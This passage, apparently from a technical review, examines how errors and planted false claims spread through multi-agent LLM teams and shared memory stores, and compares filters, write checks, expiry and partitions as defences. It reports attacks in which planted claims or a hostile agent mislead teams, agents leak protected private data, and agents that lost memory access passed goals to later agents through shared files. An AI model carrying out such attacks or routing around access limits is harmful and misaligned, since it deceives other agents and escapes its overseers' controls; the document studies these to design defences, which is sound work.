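Sharing can spread corrections as well as errors. In one set of trials, Yu, Wang and colleagues silenced the promoter halfway through and then tried two kinds of correction. Without any correction, 84 percent of the agents accepted the false claims by the end. Adding web articles that refuted the claims lowered this to 57 percent, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 28 percent. Telling agents from the start to think independently and judge the evidence had little effect, leaving acceptance at 80 percent.

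*From Spark to Fire* describes a filter meant to stop false claims before they reach other agents. It splits each outgoing message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If any claim contradicts the record, it returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence. The fast setting adds a warning to claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts and forwards them. The balanced setting checks such claims against outside evidence if they come from influential agents, and the strict setting checks them all.

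The researchers tested the filter in one chain, one mesh and one star framework, against bare and disguised claims, and compared it with three other defences. The averages were:

| Defence | Final product free of the claim | Usable and free of the claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
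| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| Safety check on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Check on who may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

The last two defences kept the claim out mostly by preventing the team from finishing. The team was still fragile, because a single message could stop it.

The filter did worse than average in some cases. In the LangGraph star, its fast setting blocked only 58 percent of the claims presented with authority. The strict setting used nearly three times as many tokens as the fast one to raise the share of usable results by five percentage points.

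The filter had to block false claims to be effective. When the researchers let it identify false claims but not block them, only 3 percent of the final products were free of the claim, about the same as with no defence. Detecting an error doesn't lower a reader's response to it if the reader still receives the message.

In the LangGraph star, the fast setting lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of infected agents at the end fell from 80 to 18 percent. The spreading condition still held because the fitted δ was zero, but at that β the linear rule gives growth of only about 12 percent per round, which is too slow to matter in a short task. The condition was therefore misleading in both cases, implying that the codeword would fade in the chain, where it reached almost everyone, and that the claim would spread in a team where the filter largely contained it.

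The filter also depends on the quality of its evidence. In these tests, it checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and many real tasks have no such reference. Its record of confirmed claims is also a shared state. If a false claim gets into that record, the filter will pass on every message that agrees with the claim and send back those that correct it.

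## Teams that share information compared with teams that do not

Agents that read one another's work can catch mistakes that each would miss alone. But an agent that has read another's answer may repeat it, in which case its own answer is no longer independent evidence. Agents that share nothing can't copy one another's errors or correct them.

### Five voters

Suppose five agents answer the same question, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is right if at least three of them are, which happens 94.2 percent of the time. If four of the agents copy the first, the vote is always unanimous but right only 80 percent of the time.

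Two copiers are enough to do this much damage because they and the agent they copy form a majority, so the other two agents can never change the result. With one copier, the vote is right 89.6 percent of the time.

Sharing does better than voting if the agents can recognise a correct answer, as they often can when the answer is a program they can test. The team then fails only if all five agents are wrong, so it succeeds 99.97 percent of the time. A vote would discard a correct answer that only one or two of them had found.

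Most real teams probably fall between these extremes. For example, a team might sometimes recognise a correct answer and otherwise adopt whichever answer came first. Such a team would have to recognise a correct answer about 71 percent of the time to match five agents that vote without talking.

Voting also requires several agents to do the same work. If each agent does a different part of a job, the others can't outvote one that gets its part wrong.

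### Isolated and communicating teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. Agents in isolated teams never communicated, while those in all-to-all teams debated in rounds and then voted. Centralised teams had a coordinator that handed out work and checked the results, and hybrid teams added some direct messages between the workers. Most teams had three workers.

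The 2026 revision of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The six benchmarks include financial analysis, web research, software repair and crafting items in Minecraft. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools and the same total computing budget, and they measured how much each arrangement amplified errors compared with a single agent. The last column below follows from their success rates:

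| Arrangement | Error amplification | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Isolated | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| All-to-all | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The isolated teams did worst on both measures, the opposite of what we would expect if sharing made teams fragile. Among the teams that communicated, however, the all-to-all teams had the highest amplification, so more sharing didn't always mean less amplification.

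A single agent is arguably the extreme case of sharing, because every step of its reasoning can draw on everything that came before. Kim and colleagues contrast this with teams, whose members have to compress what they know into messages. On average, the single agent did about as well as the best teams.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately, centralised teams succeeded 63 percent of the time and single agents 35 percent. In Minecraft crafting, where each action changes the materials available for the next, single agents succeeded 57 percent of the time, all-to-all teams 33 percent and isolated teams 17 percent.

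### What the amplification figure measures

The figure of 17.2 can't mean that isolated teams failed 17 times as often as single agents. Single agents failed on 53 percent of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.9. The first version of the paper nevertheless defined amplification as a ratio of failure rates. The revision describes the same numbers as trace-level, meaning they come from analysing the text of each run's logs. A mistake that caused a lot of extra work could probably raise such a figure without making the final answer worse.

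Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors and found far smaller differences. Communicating teams made 23 percent fewer errors than single agents on average, while isolated teams made about 5 percent more. Isolation still looks worse by this measure, but the communicating teams reduced errors instead of multiplying them by four to eight.

Communication helped more with some kinds of error than with others. The table gives the rates at which four kinds occurred:

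| Kind of error | Single agent | Isolated | All-to-all | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Calculations that drift from the true value | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misread messages or conflicting assignments | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The isolated teams' rates are all within the single agents' range. Communication reduced omissions the most, perhaps because another agent can easily supply a missing fact. It also created a new kind of error, which reached 12.4 percent in the hybrid teams. The hybrid teams also made more calculation errors than the isolated teams, at 26.4 percent, because rounding errors passed between agents.

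Amplification was also a poor predictor of success. In the first version of the paper, which covered 180 combinations on four benchmarks, it seemed to do more harm on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007). With all six benchmarks, that effect was no longer significant (p = 0.33), and neither was the effect of amplification on its own. Amplification was still associated with worse results on tasks where single agents did well (p = 0.02), but that association isn't significant after correcting for testing 19 predictors. The analysis also used the same amplification value for an arrangement across all tasks and models, so it can't easily separate amplification from other differences between the arrangements.

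The comparison is also unfair to the isolated teams because they didn't vote. The system only put their outputs together, so it had no way to outvote a mistake. The all-to-all teams both communicated and voted, and either could explain their advantage.

Splitting the budget also disadvantaged the isolated agents. The three agents took about 11 turns in total, fewer than four each, whereas a single agent took about seven. On a task that needs a long sequence of steps, such as Minecraft crafting, three agents that each stop early may do worse than one that continues.

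A fairer test would let isolated agents vote and give each enough steps to finish the task. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Smit and colleagues that debate between agents doesn't reliably outperform self-consistency, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is used. This suggests that much of a team's benefit can come from voting, without agents sharing information.

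Isolation may also do less harm with newer models. Kim and colleagues tested three of them on web research. With GPT-5.2, isolated teams did worse than a single agent, scoring 35 percent against 45 percent. They did slightly better than a single agent with Gemini 3 Pro (40 percent against 36 percent) and Gemini 3 Flash (36 percent against 34 percent). The best of the teams that communicated still beat the isolated team with all three models.

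### How many errors a reviewer catches

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, offers a simple model of why a coordinator might reduce amplification. Suppose n workers each do a different part of a job, each makes an error with probability p, and any error that survives spoils the result. Without a reviewer, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is at most np. Since one worker fails with probability p, the team can fail at most n times as often as one worker. If a coordinator catches a fraction d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d).

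In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software change and each has a 10 percent chance of error. Without a reviewer, the change fails 27.1 percent of the time, an amplification of 2.7 over a single agent's error rate. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the failure rate falls to about 14.3 percent and the amplification to 1.4.

Banu warns against applying this model to Kim and colleagues' published figures, because they are averages over very different tasks and don't estimate n or d. If the model did apply, the amplification of 17.2 for isolated teams, which is 3.9 times the 4.4 for centralised teams, would imply that the coordinator catches about 74 percent of errors.

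The figures also exceed the model's limit, which is an amplification of 3 for isolated teams of three. A figure of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. Kim and colleagues' trace measure and Banu's failure ratio therefore seem to measure different things. A coordinator helps on both measures, but this only weakly supports the model.

The model also fits actual failure rates poorly. If three workers each failed 53 percent of the time, as the single agents did, and any error spoiled the result, isolated teams would fail 90 percent of the time, but they failed only 63 percent of the time. Either the result was often usable despite one bad output, or the agents tended to fail on the same tasks.

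Banu's coordinator never makes mistakes of its own. If the reviewer in the software example also ruined the change 5 percent of the time, the failure rate would rise from 14.3 to 18.5 percent, which is still lower than with no reviewer. If it ruined the change more than about 15 percent of the time, the team would do better without it. A coordinator's errors can also spread further than a worker's, as they did in the planted-claim experiments.

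The detection rate may also depend on the source of the error. A coordinator that runs on the same model as its workers may accept the same bad arguments they do. If a developer measures d by planting random errors, the coordinator could catch most of them and still miss the mistakes its workers actually make.

### Isolated agents that make the same mistakes

Preventing agents from communicating doesn't make their errors independent. Suppose one question in ten is so misleading that all five agents get it wrong, and each agent is still right 80 percent of the time overall. Their majority vote is then right 89 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent if their errors were independent, and adding voters cannot raise it above 90 percent.

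The same limit applies to averaging. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, averaging n agents reduces the variance of the error, a measure of its typical squared size, to

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of its value for one agent. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Even a thousand would be worth no more than two.

Kim and colleagues' data suggest that isolated agents may be far from independent. On a measure where identical outputs score 1, isolated agents' outputs had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.50 for agents that debated. Debate hardly made the agents more alike, perhaps because they already ran on the same model with similar instructions. The coordinated teams had the lowest similarity, 0.41, probably because their coordinators gave the workers different jobs.

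Agents can produce similar outputs without making the same errors, though. Two agents will also write similar text when both answer correctly, or when they discuss the same company but reach opposite conclusions. A direct test would measure how often one agent is wrong on the questions another gets wrong, and compare that with the first agent's usual error rate.

In Kim and colleagues' study, mixing models brought little benefit. On web research, all-to-all teams that combined a stronger and a weaker model scored an average of 2 percentage points higher than teams using only the stronger one. In centralised teams, mixing lowered the score by an average of 12.6 points. But each mixed team used models from a single company, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and these may make many of the same mistakes.

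Other recent experiments found clearer signs of shared errors and conformity. In a study by Yu, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 agents mostly accepted the same false claims, so voting would have helped little. In a study by Lee and colleagues, one falsely confident agent in a network where every agent was connected to every other led the rest to abandon answers that were mostly correct. An early vote would have prevented this.

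### People who see one another's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied the loss of independence in people. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so they had no reason to agree for its own sake.

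When the students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues analyse this using an identity:

collective error = average individual error − diversity.

The collective error is the squared distance from the group's average estimate to the truth. The average individual error is the average squared distance from the estimates to the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the estimates to the group's average.

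For example, suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110, so the collective squared error is 100. The average individual squared error is about 967 and the diversity is about 867. If all three switch to 110, diversity drops to zero and the average individual squared error falls to 100, but the collective squared error is still 100.

Losing diversity is therefore not harmful in itself. If diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, the identity implies that individual estimates have become more accurate on average. Someone relying on one randomly chosen student would have got a more accurate estimate, on average, after the students had seen one another's answers.

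The students became more confident relative to those who saw nothing, although the group was no more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and sometimes outside it, so an observer who took the narrow range as a sign of certainty would have been misled. A program that accepts an answer because all the agents agree could make the same mistake if the agents had read one another's answers first.

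The experiment also illustrates how much the effect of sharing depends on what a group shares. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the average of the students' first guesses was 2,644, because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, which is less affected by such guesses, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues showed some groups the ordinary average, which was far too high. Seeing it may still have slightly improved their combined estimate, because most students had guessed too low and the average led them to guess higher.

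*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the experiment's results with a simple model and concludes that a group's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps or harms it. The same amount of sharing can therefore help one group and harm another.

### Answering before reading

A group can keep much of the benefit of independence if its members answer before they see what others think. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* cites experiments in which groups became more accurate when people could revise their votes after seeing others' independent votes. It argues that seeing others' votes is harmful if people don't first vote independently.

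Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each has private evidence that is right 80 percent of the time and reads all the earlier answers before giving its own. If the first two agents agree, the third should give the same answer even if its own evidence supports the other one, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Its answer then reveals nothing about its own evidence, so the fourth agent and every later agent are in the same position. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two agents start over as the first two did.

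With five agents, the majority is right 92.7 percent of the time, slightly below the 94.2 percent for independent votes. With 21 agents, it is right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for independent votes. The larger team leaves nearly all its evidence unused, even though every agent acts sensibly.

Agents that post to a common log can easily fall into this pattern, because each reads the log before it writes. A designer could have them submit their first answers privately, publish them together and then allow revisions. The team would still benefit from discussion, and it would keep a record of each agent's first answer. If the agents later agreed on a wrong answer, that record could show that their evidence had originally pointed to different answers.

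This procedure is less efficient than letting agents read first, because they may repeat one another's work. It also protects against errors that agents would pick up from one another, but not against errors in a source they all read.

### When a community gives up too early

Sharing accurate results can also lead a group to the wrong conclusion. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists choosing between two methods and found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

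In the model, the scientists know that method A works half the time. Method B works slightly more often, but they don't know whether it is better or worse than A. In every round, each scientist uses the method that seems better, then updates their belief using their own results and those of their neighbours. Everyone reports their results accurately, so chance is the only source of error.

If everyone sees everyone's results, an unlucky run with B can lead the whole community to switch to A in the same round. Nobody then tests B, so no later result can correct the mistake. In a ring, where each scientist hears from only two others, some are likely to miss the unlucky results and continue testing B. Their later successes can lead the others to return to B. Rings were therefore more likely to settle on the better method, but they took longer.

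*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions, and the advantage of rings often disappeared. Zollman had set B's success rate at 50.1 percent. With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when B's success rate was 51 percent, and zero when it was 52.5 percent or more.

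With such a small difference in success rates, chance can easily hide which method is better. If B works 50.1 percent of the time and all ten scientists test it and pool their 10,000 trials, there is still about a 42 percent chance that it succeeds in fewer than half of them. If B works 52.5 percent of the time, this almost never happens. Choosing the wrong method also matters less when B's rate is 50.1 percent, because it loses only one success in a thousand trials.

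Larger communities benefit less from isolation, and it delays their agreement more. With 100 scientists and B at 50.1 percent, the ring always found the better method, while the complete network found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the complete network. Smaller batches of trials increased the ring's advantage, because short runs are more often misleading.

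Rosenstock and colleagues never found a case in this model where the complete network was more reliable. They conclude that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data per round and two methods of similar quality. In a 2016 preprint of the paper, they call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version they are more cautious, and cite some evidence of a similar effect from two experiments with people.

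Other models give different results because their members behave differently. Rosenstock and colleagues describe work by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse. The ring performs better when they do this rarely, but the complete network performs better when they do it more often. In a model by Holman and Bruner, some members push the community towards a conclusion regardless of the evidence, and better-connected communities resist them more successfully.

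The danger in Zollman's model is that the group stops collecting evidence, which it can avoid without hiding results. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having some members keep investigating the less popular option, or requiring more data before anyone abandons it. In a team of software agents, one agent could keep testing an approach that the others dropped after a few early failures, and post its results for everyone to read.

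## Shared memory and blackboards that keep what is written

Agents can use each other's posted results later only if the shared store keeps them, but the store then keeps mistakes too. A false entry can mislead an agent every time one reads it, whereas a false message can mislead its recipients when it arrives.

### How long an error does harm

Suppose agents read a false entry in 20 percent of their tasks, adopt it half the time when they read it, and have a 1 percent chance of removing it after each task. The entry lasts 100 tasks on average and agents adopt it in a tenth of them, so it causes 10 adoptions. In general, the expected number is

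N = ra/q,

where r is the chance that an agent reads the entry during a task, a is the chance that it adopts what it reads, and q is the chance of removal per task. Raising q to 10 percent cuts the number of adoptions from 10 to 1.

The effect of sharing a store depends on how entries are removed. If agents review entries after each task and a false entry lasts for 100 tasks, ten agents sharing the store complete those tasks ten times sooner than one agent would, but they adopt the entry no more often in total. If entries instead expire after a month, ten agents do ten times as many tasks in that month and adopt the false entry ten times as often. An expiry period that is safe for one agent may therefore be too long for a team.

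An agent that adopts a false entry may also write a new one based on it. If 5 percent of adoptions lead to a new false entry, the first entry's 10 adoptions produce half an entry on average, which produces a quarter, and so on, for a total of 20 adoptions. At 10 percent, each false entry produces one more on average and the total has no limit, as in a feedback loop with a gain of 1. With the higher removal chance, the total would be about 1.1 adoptions.

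The model keeps r constant, but in many stores agents read each old entry less often as newer entries accumulate.

### Where errors get in

Agents store records of what happened, or facts and rules that they extract from those records. Extraction can introduce an error even when the source is right. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads that Alice graduated in 2012 but stores 2015. Selecting entries for novelty, recency or relevance doesn't distinguish the wrong date from the right one.

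Many systems retrieve entries by computing an embedding of the current task and fetching the records of the most similar past tasks. Similarity doesn't measure whether a record is correct, or whether an approach that worked before will work on the current task.

Summarising can remove the information a reader needs to judge a claim. "The supplier promised delivery in three days" might become "Delivery takes three days", with no sign that the claim came from the supplier. If two agents summarise the same message, a third may mistake their entries for independent evidence.

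Deleting an entry doesn't undo its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent can act on a faulty rule and later derive the same rule from the record of those actions. Deleting the original rule leaves the record and the newly derived rule in place. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists ways to recover, such as quarantining contaminated evidence and rolling back changes, but these require a log of which entries came from which.

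Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial memory service that keeps such records in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The service stores each entry with its writer, source and history, and a newer entry can mark an older one as replaced. In a test, they traced all 50 chains of four successive entries back to the right writers.

They also found that the service could reject corrections. It filters out near-duplicates before it checks for contradictions, and a correction often resembles the entry it corrects. "The meeting is on Thursday" differs from "The meeting is on Tuesday" by one word, so the filter may discard it and leave the wrong day in the store. The filter is meant to reduce clutter, but it also lowers the rate at which errors are removed.

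### Errors copied from stored experience

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much three agents copy from their memory. One agent queried health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples and worked through between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks. The researchers varied which of its own results it added to memory. Its success rate was:

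| Results added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, although the difference was negligible on network attacks. But a memory can contain many errors and still help. When a language model judged its results, the health-records agent answered at most about 750 questions correctly but added nearly 1,800 results to memory, so more than half of the new entries must have been wrong. The agent was still almost twice as accurate as it was with only its 100 correct examples.

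To isolate the effect of stored errors, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the stored paths with the true ones. The agent immediately performed better. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's approval. In another test, they added noise to the agent's initial memory and prevented the agent from adding new records. Its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, so stored errors can do harm without any feedback loop.

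Deleting the records that the health-records agent seldom retrieved shrank its memory from 1,881 records to 379 and lowered its accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. This saves space but does little about the errors that agents read most often, which they also adopt most often.

The effect of deleting records that had led to poor results depended on the judge. When the judge had access to the true answers, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When the judge was a language model, accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, probably because it also removed useful records. A higher removal rate helps only if the removed records are mostly bad.

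Stored rules may do more harm than stored records. Wang and colleagues had agents derive guidance from past records and either discard it after the task or keep it for later. They tested two models on simulated household tasks and online shopping:

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
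| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The agents kept their raw records in both cases, so an error could still return through them. The results don't establish that false rules caused the loss, because a rule that is right for one task can be unsuitable for the next, and stored rules take up space in the text the agent reads. Wang and colleagues base their claim that faulty rules lead to more faulty rules on correlations between earlier and later rules.

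### A store filled with an agent's own answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a memory store from which nothing was deleted. An agent started with ten records about one invented fact. At each of 150 steps, it read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the fact and added its answer to the store. The false records differed from the true ones by one digit, so the agent couldn't use general knowledge to tell them apart.

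When nine of the ten initial records were false, the store usually ended either mostly false or mostly true. Across 220 runs with five models, false records ended as the majority in 173 runs and as less than about a third of the store in 39. The other eight finished in between. The average across runs therefore describes hardly any of them, and a developer who tests a store once or twice could easily be misled.

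The agents became more likely to repeat the false value as they read more false records. With real facts from Wikidata, prior knowledge gave some protection. When all eight records were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the third of the facts they knew least well and 41 percent of the time for the third they knew best.

Chen and colleagues then replaced 15 of the agent's 150 answers with true records and varied the timing. False records took over in 20 percent of runs when the true ones came first, 33 percent when they were evenly spread, and 40 percent when they came last. Without any replacements, false records took over in 47 percent of runs. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the ranking was the same in a larger set with 220 runs per schedule.

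Early corrections have more effect partly because agents read them more often. A record added at the first step initially competes with only ten others, and the agent reads it about 22 times before the run ends. A record added ten steps before the end competes with about 150 others, and the agent reads it about once in every two runs.

Two common safeguards failed to correct a store that was already mostly false. The first admitted only answers that agreed with the majority of what was stored. It did no harm when the store started 10 percent false, but when the store started 90 percent false, it rejected the corrections and left the store about 99 percent false. The second labelled each record with its source, which didn't reduce takeovers because the labels didn't show which records were true.

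How the agent retrieves records matters as much as these safeguards. When Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity to the question instead of drawing them at random, takeovers fell from 53 to 3 percent in stores that started 10 percent false, but rose to 100 percent in stores that started 90 percent false. Ranking kept returning the same records, so whichever kind started ahead, true or false, usually stayed ahead. Since many real systems rank by similarity, the results with random retrieval probably overstate the danger to a mostly clean store.

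If nobody deletes anything, a shared store still contains the truth even when most of its records are false. In stores where 90 percent of the records were false, the four models tested gave the true answer in 13 to 23 percent of single attempts. But when a model answered eight times from different random selections of records, at least one answer was right for 63 to 75 percent of the questions. The system could still recover if it had an independent way to recognise the right answer.

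### Blackboards for language models

A blackboard system can include agents that check what is on the board. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a team in which a critic points out errors, a conflict-resolver finds contradictory messages and has the agents that wrote them discuss them in private, and a cleaner deletes useless or redundant messages. A control unit reads the board and chooses who acts next. The team works on each question for at most four rounds.

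The team averaged 81.7 percent across six sets of questions on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The best fixed team scored 80.6 percent, and a single Qwen model that wrote out its reasoning scored 80.1 percent. On the harder mathematics set, the single model outscored the team, 76.4 percent to 72.8 percent. The team mixed Qwen with a Llama model that was weaker at mathematics, and a version with only Qwen agents scored 78.6 percent.

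When the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points on the three sets that Han and Zhang tested. The smallest drop amounts to a single question. Without the control unit, accuracy hardly changed, but the system used about three to four and a half times as many tokens.

Han and Zhang did not test the team without its critic or its conflict-resolver, and they planted no false messages, so their results don't show whether those two roles stop errors. The experiment also provides little evidence about persistence, since an error on the board can do harm for at most four rounds.

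Other systems use the board to avoid repeating mistakes. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming system that stores failed tests and notes on repairs to guide later attempts at the same problem. With up to five submissions per problem, the system solved 7 of 13 problems in each of two programming contests, while the best competing system solved 5. Its search method may account for some of that advantage. Failed tests are also fairly safe to store, because an agent can rerun them instead of trusting the entry.

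Nakamura and colleagues measured how a compromised agent or board affected scores in Terrarium's meeting task. The team normally scored about 82 out of 100. One hostile agent lowered the score by 0.1 points and false messages on the board lowered it by 1 to 2.7 points, while ordinary scores varied by about 9 points between runs. They describe the losses as not significant but also write that one hostile agent is enough to misalign the whole system, a claim the measured losses don't support.

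Other kinds of attack succeeded completely. Agents disclosed private information that their instructions told them to protect, and overloading the agents with text stopped the team in all 30 runs. Terrarium's board never deletes anything, so agents that read it must process everything anyone has posted. In these tests, the system with shared state was much more fragile at keeping secrets and staying available than at reaching good decisions.

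### What safeguards change and what they cost

A write check reduces the number of false entries that enter the store. In Zhang and Li's version, a language model rates how well the source supports a new fact five times, and the system stores the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7. They tested it on facts from real conversations, after altering half of the facts. The check reduced the share of stored facts that were false from 50 percent to 34 percent in one set of conversations and to 37 percent in another.

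These figures are similar, but the trade-offs behind them are very different. In the first set, the check stopped about 70 percent of the false facts but also rejected 42 percent of the true ones, often because speakers had only implied them. In the second set, it rejected only 7 percent of the true facts but stopped less than half of the false ones. The researchers had put the correct facts in memory beforehand, where the check could find them. A real store might not contain the correct facts yet, so the check could do worse.

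The formula for N allows a comparison with other safeguards. Suppose agents propose one false entry and one true entry, and each would normally lead to 10 adoptions. The write check's figures below come from Zhang and Li's first set, and the others are invented for illustration:

| Safeguard | Quantity changed | False adoptions | True adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 10 |
| Write check | Entry | 3 | 5.8 |
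| Source labels that halve trust in false entries and lower trust in true ones by a tenth | Adoption | 5 | 9 |
| Expiry that raises removal from 1% to 10% per task | Removal | 1 | 1 |
| Private partitions that limit each entry to one of five equal teams | Reach | 2 | 2 |

Expiry and partitions reduce false adoptions the most here, but they reduce true adoptions equally, so half of all adoptions are still false. They are still worthwhile if a false adoption does much more harm than a true one does good, or if false entries would otherwise reproduce faster than agents remove them. Checks on writes, and labels on entries, can lower the false share of adoptions if they distinguish true entries from false ones.

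A write check also takes time. Zhang and Li's check took about a third of a second per fact when it used five ratings. A version with a single yes-or-no judgement took less than a tenth as long but was less reliable on real conversations. Poor evidence makes a write check unreliable, just as it does the message filter that compares claims with a record of confirmed ones.

Source labels take up storage and reading time, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that readers gain little from labels that don't indicate reliability. Labels may be most useful for removing bad information. A developer who discovers that a source was wrong can use them to find its entries and whatever agents derived from those entries.

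Expiry forces agents to rediscover facts that were still true. This is especially harmful for facts that agents rarely need but must not lose, such as a customer's allergy. Removing entries only after evidence of harm avoids some of this loss, but Xiong and colleagues found that it requires a reliable judge. It also leaves each false entry in place until the entry has done some damage.

Private partitions make teams repeat one another's work and prevent one team from correcting another's mistakes. They can also leak. Margalit and colleagues found that an agent could read another team's entries by requesting them by identifier, a gap the operator closed during the study. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents, after losing access to their memory system, passed goals to later agents through shared files. A partition therefore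 limits how far text spreads only if it covers every place where agents can leave text for one another.
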